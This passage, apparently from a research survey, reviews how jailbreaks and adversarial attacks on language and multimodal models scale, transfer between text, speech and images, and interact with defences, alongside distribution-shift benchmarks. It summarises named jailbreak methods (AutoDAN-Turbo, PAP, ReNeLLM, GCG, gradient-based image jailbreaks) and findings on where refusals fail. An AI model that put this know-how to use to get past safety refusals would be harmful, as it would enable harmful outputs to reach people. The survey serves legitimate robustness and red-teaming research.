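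Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed power law at all. The argument starts from the fact that some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose half of the requests have a 10 percent chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.1 percent chance. The share of requests that still hold out is then:

| Attempts | Requests still refused |
|---|---|
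| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% |

At first, attempts succeed almost only on the easy requests. After a thousand attempts they are succeeding on the hard ones too, and the share of requests that have resisted every attempt drops more and more steeply, so no single exponent describes the whole curve. In Biroli's model, difficulty varies smoothly instead of taking two values, and the exponent rises slowly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. With a finite list of requests, the decline eventually depends mainly on the hardest one and becomes exponential, as in the last row of the table. Biroli therefore attributes the exponential decline in earlier work to the size of the dataset.

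In Biroli's tests, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Some of this rise would occur even if the formula from Hughes and colleagues were right, because it describes −log(ASR), while Biroli measures the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. The two are nearly equal only when most requests have succeeded. Under the formula, however, Biroli's exponent would level off at b, far below 2 in the example above.

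Biroli's model also forecasts better than a rival method with a fixed exponent. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variations per request, then predicted the share of requests for which every variation would fail, at up to 10,000 variations. On two AI models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with factors of 1.7 and 2 for the rival method.

The new account has been tested only on text, in five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request instead of misspelling words. The main automated judge was also unreliable, since people who checked the answers it flagged for one model found only 14 percent of them harmful. The main forecasting result still held under a stricter judge.

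The dispute weakens the evidence that similar slopes provide about clustering. If the exponent keeps changing, text, images and audio could have similar slopes over one range of attempts and different slopes over another. Researchers would have to repeat Biroli's method on images and audio to find out whether the spread of difficulty differs by modality.

### Text attacks read aloud

Random changes test each modality separately. Having a speech synthesiser read a text jailbreak aloud tests transfer more directly. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five omni-models, each a single model trained to take text, images and audio into a shared internal representation. The paper used 100 harmful requests and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how specifically and convincingly it complied.

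| Attack | As text | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| PAP, which uses persuasion | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task | 0.71 | 0.45 |

All three attacks were less effective when spoken but still worked often. Spoken PAP did better than four attacks designed for audio, which averaged between 0.23 and 0.62. Much of PAP's drop came from one model, InteractiveOmni, where its score fell from 0.83 to 0.35. On the other four models, its average fell only from 0.82 to 0.78.

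These drops probably overstate how well the models resist spoken attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM refine a prompt over as many as 20 rounds, but here they refined only the text versions, not the spoken ones. An attacker who refined prompts based on the model's responses to speech might close some of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also derived a limit on how far text and speech can differ. Once a request reaches the later layers of an omni-model, the rest of the computation sees only an internal representation z. Let f(z) be the probability that the model then gives an unsafe answer. The same f applies to text and speech, so a difference in average safety can come only from a difference in which representations occur. Because f lies between 0 and 1, its average can't differ by more than the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to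 any set of representations. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then gives

|P(unsafe, speech) − P(unsafe, text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

Here δ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of a spoken request's representation under speech and its likelihood under text. A divergence of 0.02 means a typical ratio of 1.02, so the two distributions are almost indistinguishable. A divergence of 3.33 means a typical ratio of 28. Once δ reaches 2, the bound is 1 or more and no longer rules out any gap.

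The researchers estimated the divergence for two models, which makes it possible to compare the bound with the actual gaps in score:

| Model and attack | Divergence | Largest gap allowed | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.61 |
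| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.47 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.48 |

The bound holds in both cases where it is informative, but two cases are weak evidence, and the divergence predicts the gap poorly. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM have almost the same gap although their divergences differ fifteenfold. This doesn't contradict the theory, under which close representations are sufficient for an attack to transfer but need not be necessary.

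The estimates are also uncertain. To make them stable, Chen and colleagues first compressed each representation to 15 dimensions. Compression can hide differences between speech and text but can't create them, so the true divergence could be larger, and the true limit looser, than the values in the table. The close match for PAP, 0.09 against 0.10, may be partly luck.

ReNeLLM probably transfers poorly because its prompts rely on punctuation and layout, which a speech synthesiser drops or reads out inconsistently. Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o's audio version, the most capable of the five models, still scored 0.74 and 0.69 on the spoken prompts. Understanding speech better seems to have made them more vulnerable to this attack.

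The same mathematics applies to refusals. If a model refuses a text request and represents the spoken version in nearly the same way, it should refuse that too. Aligning modalities therefore spreads good behaviour as well as bad, which would make failures cluster by model instead of by modality. In the extreme case, a system transcribes speech perfectly and passes only the transcript to a language model, so δ = 0 and there is no gap.

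### Models that refuse text but answer speech

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, attacks were weaker when spoken. Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Beyond Text*. They tested seven models and report almost no successful attacks through text, but success rates as high as 89 percent through pictures and 75 percent through audio.

Much of the conflict disappears when we look at what each study did to the text. Many of Kumar and colleagues' requests already used common jailbreak wording, such as role-play or a fictional scenario, but the attacks they added worked only through pictures and sound. Chen and colleagues' attacks rewrote the text itself, trying many versions of each request. Here are the results for GPT-4o's audio version in both studies, with Kumar and colleagues' figures limited to requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear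 weapons:

| Form of the request | Kumar and colleagues (success rate) | Chen and colleagues (score, best attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, before the attack | Near 0% | 0.06 |
| Speech, before the attack | 25% | 0.04 |
| Text, after the attack | Not tested | 0.80 |
| Speech, after the attack | 74% | 0.74 |

The two columns use different measures and requests, so only the pattern within each is informative. Attacking the request has a large effect in both. Kumar and colleagues never altered the text in a way comparable to the speech, for example with misspellings, so the high rate for speech after the attack doesn't by itself show a weakness specific to speech.

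In their test of unaltered speech, however, where a speech synthesiser read these requests aloud, GPT-4o's audio version complied with 25 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 19 percent. With about 100 requests per condition, chance can't explain a gap between near zero and 25 percent. Refusals apparently did fail to carry over from text to speech, at least for this subject. For most other kinds of harmful content, the success rate for unaltered speech was near zero, which agrees with Chen and colleagues.

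The comparison still has gaps. The text result for GPT-4o comes from a version released in August 2024, and the audio result comes from a separate audio model released that October. Kumar and colleagues describe text baselines for the vision models but not for the two Gemini models. They also describe Llama 4 as weak on pictures and robust on audio, and Gemini as the reverse, but this contrast is unsupported because their list of tested models includes neither Llama 4 on audio nor Gemini on pictures.

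Chen and colleagues' bound suggests a way to settle the remaining question. It implies that a gap of g requires a divergence of at least 2g², so a 25-point gap between text and speech requires at least 0.125, and a 74-point gap at least 1.1. If researchers found that a single version of a model represented weapons requests almost identically in text and speech, a 25-point gap would contradict the theory. A larger divergence for those requests than for others would help explain why refusals failed on weapons in particular.

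Researchers also need to be careful about what they count as a refusal. Chen and colleagues found that, on plain requests, the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 10 percent in text to 26 percent in speech, but the harm score hardly changed. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing multimodal models, separates direct refusals, indirect refusals and answers that don't respond to the request. These distinctions matter when comparing modalities, because a model that mishears a request may give a harmless answer without refusing.

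### Refusals when inputs are combined

Users often send a picture with typed text, or speech with video. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tested eleven omni-models on such combinations. In every model, safety scores fell as the number of modalities in the input rose from one to two to three. Seven of the eleven did worst when the input combined text, sound and vision. Average scores do not show all of the danger, because only one model kept its safety score above 0.70 on its worst combination.

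Additional modalities could provide more ways to disguise a request or take a model further from its safety training. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) separates the parts of the input more clearly by crossing three types of typed question with eight image conditions in ten vision-language models, which take text and pictures. When the typed question was harmful, five of the models refused over 90 percent of the time regardless of the picture. When the question was harmless but the picture contained harmful content, nine of the ten refused less than 26 percent of the time.

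Pictures of harmful written text fell in between, with refusal rates of 10 to 60 percent. The study's explanation is that the models read the words, which trigger refusals learned from text. On this account, refusal depends mainly on whether the model recognises harmful language, rather than on whether the request arrives as an image. This fits the idea that safety training covers text better than other inputs, though no experiment in the study varied safety training to confirm it.

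*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) added a blank image to typed requests, which left their meaning unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose by 27.6 percentage points, while MiMo-VL's fell. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the model, which counts against any general rule that adding images weakens safety.

The study looked for where the change happens by measuring a refusal signal, a direction in a model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. In three of the five models, the blank image shifted this signal before the model produced the first word of its answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the shift accounted for 56 percent of the change in refusals, or 83 percent when the image came before the request. In the other two models, the effect didn't appear in this signal, so something else must be involved.

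The modality of the training data can also affect how much training weakens refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) trained audio models further on harmless data, once as speech and once as text, and measured the refusal signal afterwards. In the model AF3, speech weakened the signal but text did not. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both weakened it, and text weakened it more.

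The study explains its results by how each model takes in sound. AF3 represents speech in a part of its internal space that safety training barely covered, so further training on speech can erode refusals there while training on text leaves them intact. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text affect the same boundary between refusing and answering, which the developers trained through the text pathway. If this is right, developers need to know how a model connects speech to text to predict whether harmless speech data will make it less safe.

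## Experiments that change how inputs are encoded

The results for AF3 and Qwen2.5-Omni suggest that a model's weaknesses depend partly on how data enter it. Images and text usually enter in very different forms. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, check whether the model has moved towards the wrong answer, and keep going. Text is discrete, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". (Tables often contain both kinds of value, with rules about which combinations make sense.)

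If encoding is the reason image and text models fail differently, changing the encoding should change the failures even when the modality stays the same. Some experiments turn images into tokens, while others alter the continuous numbers that represent words inside a language model.

### Why images looked like the easier target

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make chatbots produce toxic phrases using either text or images. The best text attack on Vicuna, an open chatbot fine-tuned to avoid harmful output, succeeded only 8 percent of the time, even when the attackers could freely choose 30 tokens. Mini GPT-4 adds an image-reading component to the same, unchanged Vicuna model. Image attacks succeeded every time on Mini GPT-4 and on the two other multimodal systems in the study.

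Carlini and colleagues suspected that safety training appeared to protect against text but not images because the text attacks were weak. To test this, they searched by brute force for short strings that made GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produce a very unlikely word. This gave them a set of problems with known solutions, on which they ran two text attacks. The better attack solved 11.1 percent of the problems and the other solved 3.1 percent. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the better attack still solved only 30.6 percent. The researchers conjectured that a stronger text attack would also succeed against chatbots with safety training.

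Later work supports the conjecture. The gradient-guided GCG attack, which appeared later in 2023, was much stronger, and the random variations that Hughes and colleagues tried worked better on text than on images. Text attacks had been hard to find because text is discrete, and for a while that difficulty looked like robustness.

### What adversarial training costs

Discreteness has also served to explain why one defence seems to cost less for text than for images. Adversarial training solves a minimum over a maximum:

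min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ], with δ no larger than ε.

L is the model's loss, θ its weights, and E an average over the training examples. Training alternates between two steps. The maximization step finds the allowed change to each example that raises the loss most, and the minimization step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples.

Suppose one model uses fragile features and has a loss of 0.2 on ordinary photographs and 2.0 after the worst change. A second model ignores those features and has losses of 0.4 and 0.7. Ordinary training favours the first model because 0.2 is less than 0.4, while adversarial training favours the second because 0.7 is less than 2.0.

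Adversarial training can make vision models much less accurate on ordinary images. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ordinary training gave 76.1 percent accuracy. Adversarial training against changes of half a brightness step gave 73.7 percent, and accuracy fell to 69.1 percent for two steps, 63.9 for four and 54.5 for eight. Language models had seemed not to lose accuracy this way, and some had even become more accurate. Mao and colleagues suggested that this is because text is discrete. The noise that an attack adds to a photograph doesn't occur in real photographs, but people do make typing errors, so training on adversarial text helps models handle ordinary text.

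An experiment on film reviews suggests the opposite. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained versions of BERT to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Three versions learned from reviews in which an attack had swapped words, which is a discrete change. Another learned from small continuous changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. A further version used no attack and instead added reviews that a program had translated into another language and back. They then tested every version with four word-swapping attacks. The table gives percentages for two collections of reviews, MR and IMDB, with the three versions trained on swapped words averaged.

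| Training | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.3 | 93.5 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| Word-level attacks | 84.0 | 92.6 | 56.5 | 53.8 |
| Embedding-level attacks | 86.6 | 93.8 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Back-translation | 85.0 | 93.4 | 56.5 | 41.6 |

The word-level methods lost about a point of accuracy, while the continuous, embedding-level method gained. If discreteness were the source of the accuracy gain, the word-level methods should have produced it too. The gap was wider when models trained on MR were tested on Yelp reviews, where ordinary training gave 87.1 percent, the word-level methods between 80.4 and 83.6, and the embedding-level method 88.2. In addition, one of the two language studies that Mao and colleagues cite for the discreteness idea perturbed embeddings, which are continuous.

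The word-level methods did resist attacks better, though the test favoured them because all four attacks also swap words. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the methods' lower accuracy to changes in meaning. If an attack replaces "sharp" with "bitter" in praise of a comedy, the review may no longer be positive, but the model still trains on it with a positive label.

This may also be why adversarial training rarely made Howe and colleagues' text classifiers less accurate, since those attacks were discrete too but only added tokens. The embedding changes were tiny and probably left the meaning intact as well. Adversarial training may therefore reduce accuracy when attacks, continuous or discrete, damage the evidence for the correct answer. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

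### Training on visual words

Mao and colleagues tried to bring the supposed advantage of text to images, in a method called Discrete Adversarial Training. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder divides a photograph into patches and replaces each patch with the nearest entry in a codebook of 16,384 "visual words". A decoder turns the words back into a photograph.
2. The method calculates a change to the photograph that should raise the classifier's loss.
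3. It encodes and decodes the changed photograph, which switches some of the visual words, and trains the classifier on the result.

In the formula, L(x + δ, y, θ) becomes L(Q(x + δ), y, θ), where Q stands for encoding and decoding. The limit ε disappears because the codebook already restricts what the altered photograph can look like.

ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 76.13 to 76.52 percent, and its accuracy under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues rose from 12.19 to 30.66 percent. A vision transformer's accuracy rose from 79.91 to 81.46 percent on ordinary photographs and from 44.32 to 51.82 percent under the attack. Control experiments on ResNet-50, which Mao and colleagues put in an appendix, weaken these results as evidence for the discreteness idea.

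| Training photographs | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.13 | 12.19 |
| Rebuilt from visual words, no attack | 76.38 | 23.94 |
| Rebuilt, 3.8% of words replaced at random | 76.47 | 29.01 |
| Rebuilt, 3.8% of words changed by the attack | 76.52 | 30.66 |
| Rebuilt, 7% changed by the attack | 75.93 | 34.47 |
| Rebuilt, 13% changed by the attack | 74.28 | 36.20 |

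The method gains 18.5 points under attack, but it gains 16.8 with random replacements and nearly 12 when it only rebuilds the photographs. The adversarial part adds 1.65 points. It also adds 0.05 points of ordinary accuracy, less than the 0.1-point standard deviation that D'Amour and colleagues found across copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds. Most of the benefit seems to come from varied training pictures rather than from adversarial training on discrete inputs. When the attack changes more words, the usual drop in accuracy returns.

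Mao and colleagues remove the encoder and decoder after training, so the finished classifier takes ordinary pixels rather than discrete inputs. When they kept both in place, accuracy under the one-step attack rose to 55.4 percent, while ordinary accuracy fell to 74.8 percent. But a one-step attack is a weak test. They also tried AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, though only with changes of up to one brightness step. This makes their method hard to compare with ordinary adversarial training, which reduced accuracy more but prepared models for changes up to eight times as large.

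### Image tokens under attack

Many newer multimodal models process pictures as tokens. An encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, a quantizer replaces each list with the nearest codebook entry, and the model processes the entries much as it processes words. This rounding might protect the model by removing small changes to the picture.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found no such protection. With a tokenizer called UniTok, average accuracy on three sets of photographs fell from 84.1 percent to zero when an attacker could change each pixel value by two brightness steps. In models built on another tokenizer, TiTok, even attacks that failed to fool the model changed an average of 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens. Rounding therefore removed almost none of the attacker's changes. The model could still recognise those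 pictures, presumably because the new tokens were close in meaning to the old ones.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then adversarially trained the UniTok encoder and left everything else alone. The results are average accuracies in percent.

| Largest change in training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of 2 steps | Attack of 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 steps | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
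| 8 steps | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| 12 steps | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 |
| 16 steps | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 |

So the trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains when images become tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discreteness removes it. The repair also worked in larger systems. A chatbot that uses UniTok to read pictures answered questions about them with 66.9 percent accuracy, which a two-step attack cut to 10.0 percent. With the encoder from the eight-step row and the same language model, accuracy was 59.1 percent on unaltered pictures and 47.1 percent under attack.

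The training objective also mattered. Bhagwatkar and colleagues usually trained the encoder, without labels, to give an altered image nearly the same representation as the original. They also trained a whole classifier, including its TiTok tokenizer, to name objects despite attacks. This classifier did better at naming objects, but when they reused its tokenizer for matching images with text, accuracy on unaltered inputs was 31.8 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for the original tokenizer and 58.0 percent for the one trained without labels.

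*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) describes attacks on Chameleon, a Meta model that turns each picture into 1,024 tokens and was trained on text and images together from the start. Chameleon's quantizer chooses each token by finding the nearest entry in a codebook. A small change to a pixel usually leaves that choice the same, but at some point the choice switches abruptly, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore trained small networks to imitate the tokenizer smoothly and calculated gradients through those. One network imitated the tokenizer's choice of token, and the other imitated the numbers that represent the token inside the model. The table shows the percentage of 80 harmful requests on which each attack worked.

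| Attack | Through the imitation | Through the real tokenizer | With a defence trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, imitating token choice | 71.3 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Image, imitating internal numbers | 70.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Text (GCG) | – | 63.8 | 10.0 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that image attacks outperform text attacks, with success rates of 71.3 and 63.8 percent. That is a difference of six requests out of 80, and it holds only if the attacker can replace part of the model with the imitation. Image attacks did worse than text attacks when they went through the real tokenizer. Tokenizing seems to have removed the advantage that Carlini and colleagues saw, at least for now. The image attacks still used less than half as much computing per success, and their success rate depended heavily on the settings of the imitation, so a better imitation might restore the advantage. Treating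 the failure of a weak attack as evidence that the model is robust would repeat the mistake of 2023.

The last column shows that a defence trained on one modality can also protect another. Rando and colleagues trained Circuit Breakers, a method that acts on a model's internal representations, only on text. They then built new attacks against the defended model, using the imitations for images, and it resisted the image attacks even better than the text attacks. This fits the bound Chen and colleagues derived for speech, under which similar internal representations lead to similar behaviour. However, about a third of the answers under image attack were neither refusals nor harmful, and the defended model often produced gibberish, so part of its safety may come from not working properly.

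Another defence, used by some developers, is to filter out inputs with high perplexity, meaning that the model finds the tokens improbable. This would catch the text attacks, which raised average perplexity by 2.51 per token, but not the image attacks, which were slightly more probable than ordinary pictures.

### Why some attacks transfer

Altered photographs that fool one image classifier often fool others, and text jailbreaks often work on several language models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) expected pictures that jailbreak one vision-language model to work on others too, and tested this on more than 40 models. Every picture jailbroke the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other model, even when the two models shared a language model or a vision component. Pictures that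 jailbroke eight models at once still failed on models outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested cases where attacks should transfer more easily. They took models with identical starting weights and partly different training data, and scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. An image made to attack one model raised the score on another from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the model it was made for. Further training on the same data weakened the effect. When the models differed only in whether developers had first trained the connection between vision and language separately, the attack did not transfer. An image made to attack eight very similar models together transferred strongly to a ninth, but not to the model with the separate training stage.

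Neither modality nor continuous encoding explains why jailbreak images fail to transfer between models. Image classifiers also take continuous pixels, and attacks transfer between them. Chameleon converts images into tokens, yet Rando and colleagues found that jailbreak images made for one Chameleon model worked on none of the requests when tried on a larger one. On another model, the images worked on 10.0 percent of requests, but that model answered 8.8 percent without any attack. Text attacks reached 41.3 percent on that same model, though a version built from more examples reached only 7.5 percent.

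Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it acts. A data-space attack changes the input, which all models share, while a representation-space attack changes the numbers inside one model, which another model may arrange differently.

They prove the point for a simple network. It turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs f(x) = w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. Now build a copy that rotates the representation by Q⁻¹ and adjusts the weights to match:

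φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw, so w′·φ′(x) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x).

The two networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones. Any data-space attack therefore does exactly the same harm to both.

A representation-space attack adds a change δ to the internal numbers. It moves the original network's output by w·δ and the copy's by w′·δ = w·(Qδ). For a change of fixed length, the most harmful direction in the original network is along w. The share of the harm that transfers is then

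R = w·(Qw) / |w|² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. With two internal numbers and a quarter turn, for example, R is zero. The attack pushes on the number that the original network uses, but the copy keeps that information in the other one.

If Q is a random rotation, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/H. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the copy in the harmless direction. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, a common width for language models, this is 0.012, so only about 1 percent of the effect carries over. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

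Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and may not be randomly oriented, so they ran tests on ten copies of ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10, that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the pixels worked nearly as well on other copies as on the ones they were made for. Attacks on internal layers succeeded against their own targets but mostly failed on other copies, with some transfer at the earliest layer, where the copies had presumably diverged least. Modality, architecture, training method and data were all the same, so none of them can explain the difference in transfer.

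In language models, the researchers replaced a text attack with a string of 80 continuously adjustable embeddings. These strings rarely worked on other models of the same width, unlike the text strings from GCG. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from images because the attack's success varied a lot between runs, even on the model it targeted.

Gupta and colleagues built text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others from the same family. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The attacks tended to succeed more often when the models shared a language model, while a shared vision component made little difference. Text attacks can therefore transfer within the same family of models in which image attacks had failed to transfer.

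To explain why image attacks failed to transfer, the researchers treat an image as a disturbance to the language model's internal state rather than as data. This is the least convincing step, because different models can receive the same pixels, just as they can receive the same words. Changing a pixel is a data-space attack under the proof's definitions, and it would transfer perfectly between two models that computed the same function. The measurements support a narrower explanation. Each model has a projector, which converts the vision component's output into a form the language model can use, and no two projectors represented the same pictures alike. When the researchers attacked the projector's output instead of the picture, the attacks did transfer. Differences between projectors also fit the earlier failure to transfer between models with different training stages, since those stages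 determine how the projector learns.

Representation-space attacks can transfer between models whose internal representations are closely aligned. Gupta and colleagues produced 13 closely related models by fine-tuning a Llama model on three datasets and saving it at several points. Strings of embeddings transferred consistently between these models, often with no loss. The average cosine similarity between two of these models' representations was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Some independent pairs nevertheless scored as high as 0.99 on centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Those pairs had similar structure in different orientations, much as in the proof, and the similar structure alone was not enough for an attack to transfer.

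Later attacks have weakened the original finding about images. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report jailbreak images that were optimised on a single model and transfer to others. They attribute earlier failures to images that fitted the attacked model too closely. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports highly transferable image attacks on leading multimodal models and links them to a semantic space that images and text share across the models' later layers. If models' representations become more alike as developers train them on similar data, image attacks should transfer more often, and Schaeffer and colleagues' contrast between images and text should shrink.

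## Benchmarks of distribution shift in images, text, speech and tables

Distribution shift usually arises without an attacker searching for a model's weak points. To measure its effect, researchers test many models on two datasets, one that resembles the training data and one that differs from it. They then plot each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the ordinary data. On many benchmarks the points fall close to a straight line, although D'Amour and colleagues found that models with the same accuracy on ordinary data can differ a lot in stress tests.

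### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from modern networks to random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input from the most similar training examples. Before fitting each line, they converted every accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This stretches the ends of the scale, where each extra point of accuracy is harder to gain. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

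| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
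| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

Where the line fits well, it fits both old and new kinds of model. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. So for these shifts, the training method affects shifted accuracy mainly by changing ordinary accuracy. This may explain some of the gains from generative classifiers, whose ordinary accuracy on satellite images rose along with their shifted accuracy.

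The evidence for text is thinner. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work on SQuAD, a benchmark in which models answer questions about short passages. Researchers built new test sets in the same way as the original, and models' scores on the old and new sets were almost perfectly correlated. But Miller and colleagues also cite language tests in which models with similar ordinary accuracy diverged under shift, so text seems to have exceptions too.

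Because of the line, a small drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. Effective robustness instead measures how far a model is above the line. Suppose the line subtracts 0.34 on the stretched scale. Here are three invented models, with accuracies in percent.

| Model | Ordinary | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
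| B | 90 | 83 | 83 | 0 |
| C | 75 | 63 | 69 | 6 |

Model B has the highest accuracy on the shifted data and loses 7 points where A loses 12, but both do exactly as well as the line predicts, and only C does better.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95 percent ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent (chance level) to 95 percent on the new slides. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so the random seed can't fully explain it. Strong augmentation reduced the spread considerably.

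The type of disturbance matters even when the pictures are the same. The line closely fits results on CIFAR-10 pictures with fog but poorly fits results on pictures with random noise. Giving the noise the same correlations between pixels as real photographs raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93. All of these tests use images, so data type can't explain why the line fits some results better than others.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines occur. Two classes form round clouds of points with spread σ, centred at μ and −μ. A shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. For a linear classifier whose weights have direction w, where w and Δ both have length 1,

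Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (β/γσ) w·Δ.

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an ordinary accuracy of 95 percent falls to about 87.5 percent under the shift. Only w·Δ can move a classifier off the line, and in d dimensions its typical size is about 1/√d, because two random directions are nearly perpendicular. This size is 0.018 for a picture with 3,072 values but 0.22 for a table with 20 columns. If the model applied to tables, we should expect much more scatter around the line for them.

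An attacker who knows w can instead choose Δ to point directly against it, so two models on the same line under natural shifts can still differ greatly under attack. The formula also suggests that a model could rise above the line if its training data contain information about Δ, because its weights would then no longer be independent of the shift.

### Tables and the mix of answers

Gardner and colleagues tested 19 methods on the 15 tasks in TableShift and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on ordinary data and the change in label distribution (how much the proportion of each correct answer differs between the two datasets) together explained 99 percent of the variation in accuracy on shifted data.

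These figures are weaker evidence for a line than they look. Miller and colleagues fitted each line to many models on one pair of datasets, whereas Gardner and colleagues pooled all 15 tasks. Most models have high accuracy on both datasets of an easy task and low accuracy on both datasets of a hard one. That alone produces a correlation, even if the models within each task show no pattern. The label change is also the same for every model on a task, so it mainly helps explain differences between tasks.

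Label change can reduce accuracy without making the model worse at recognising either class. Suppose a lender's model correctly identifies 90 percent of the people who will repay and 60 percent of those who will default. If 70 percent of applicants repay, its accuracy is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 percent. If 30 percent repay, its accuracy falls to 69 percent.

In tables, too, changing the training method helped little. The 19 methods included several training objectives designed for distribution shift, but no method consistently beat gradient-boosted trees. The specialised objectives narrowed the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by lowering ordinary accuracy rather than raising shifted accuracy.

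### What lifted CLIP above the line

OpenAI's CLIP models were an exception in images. A typical ImageNet model loses about 12 points of accuracy on the newly collected ImageNet test set, but CLIP loses only about 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested the possible causes separately.

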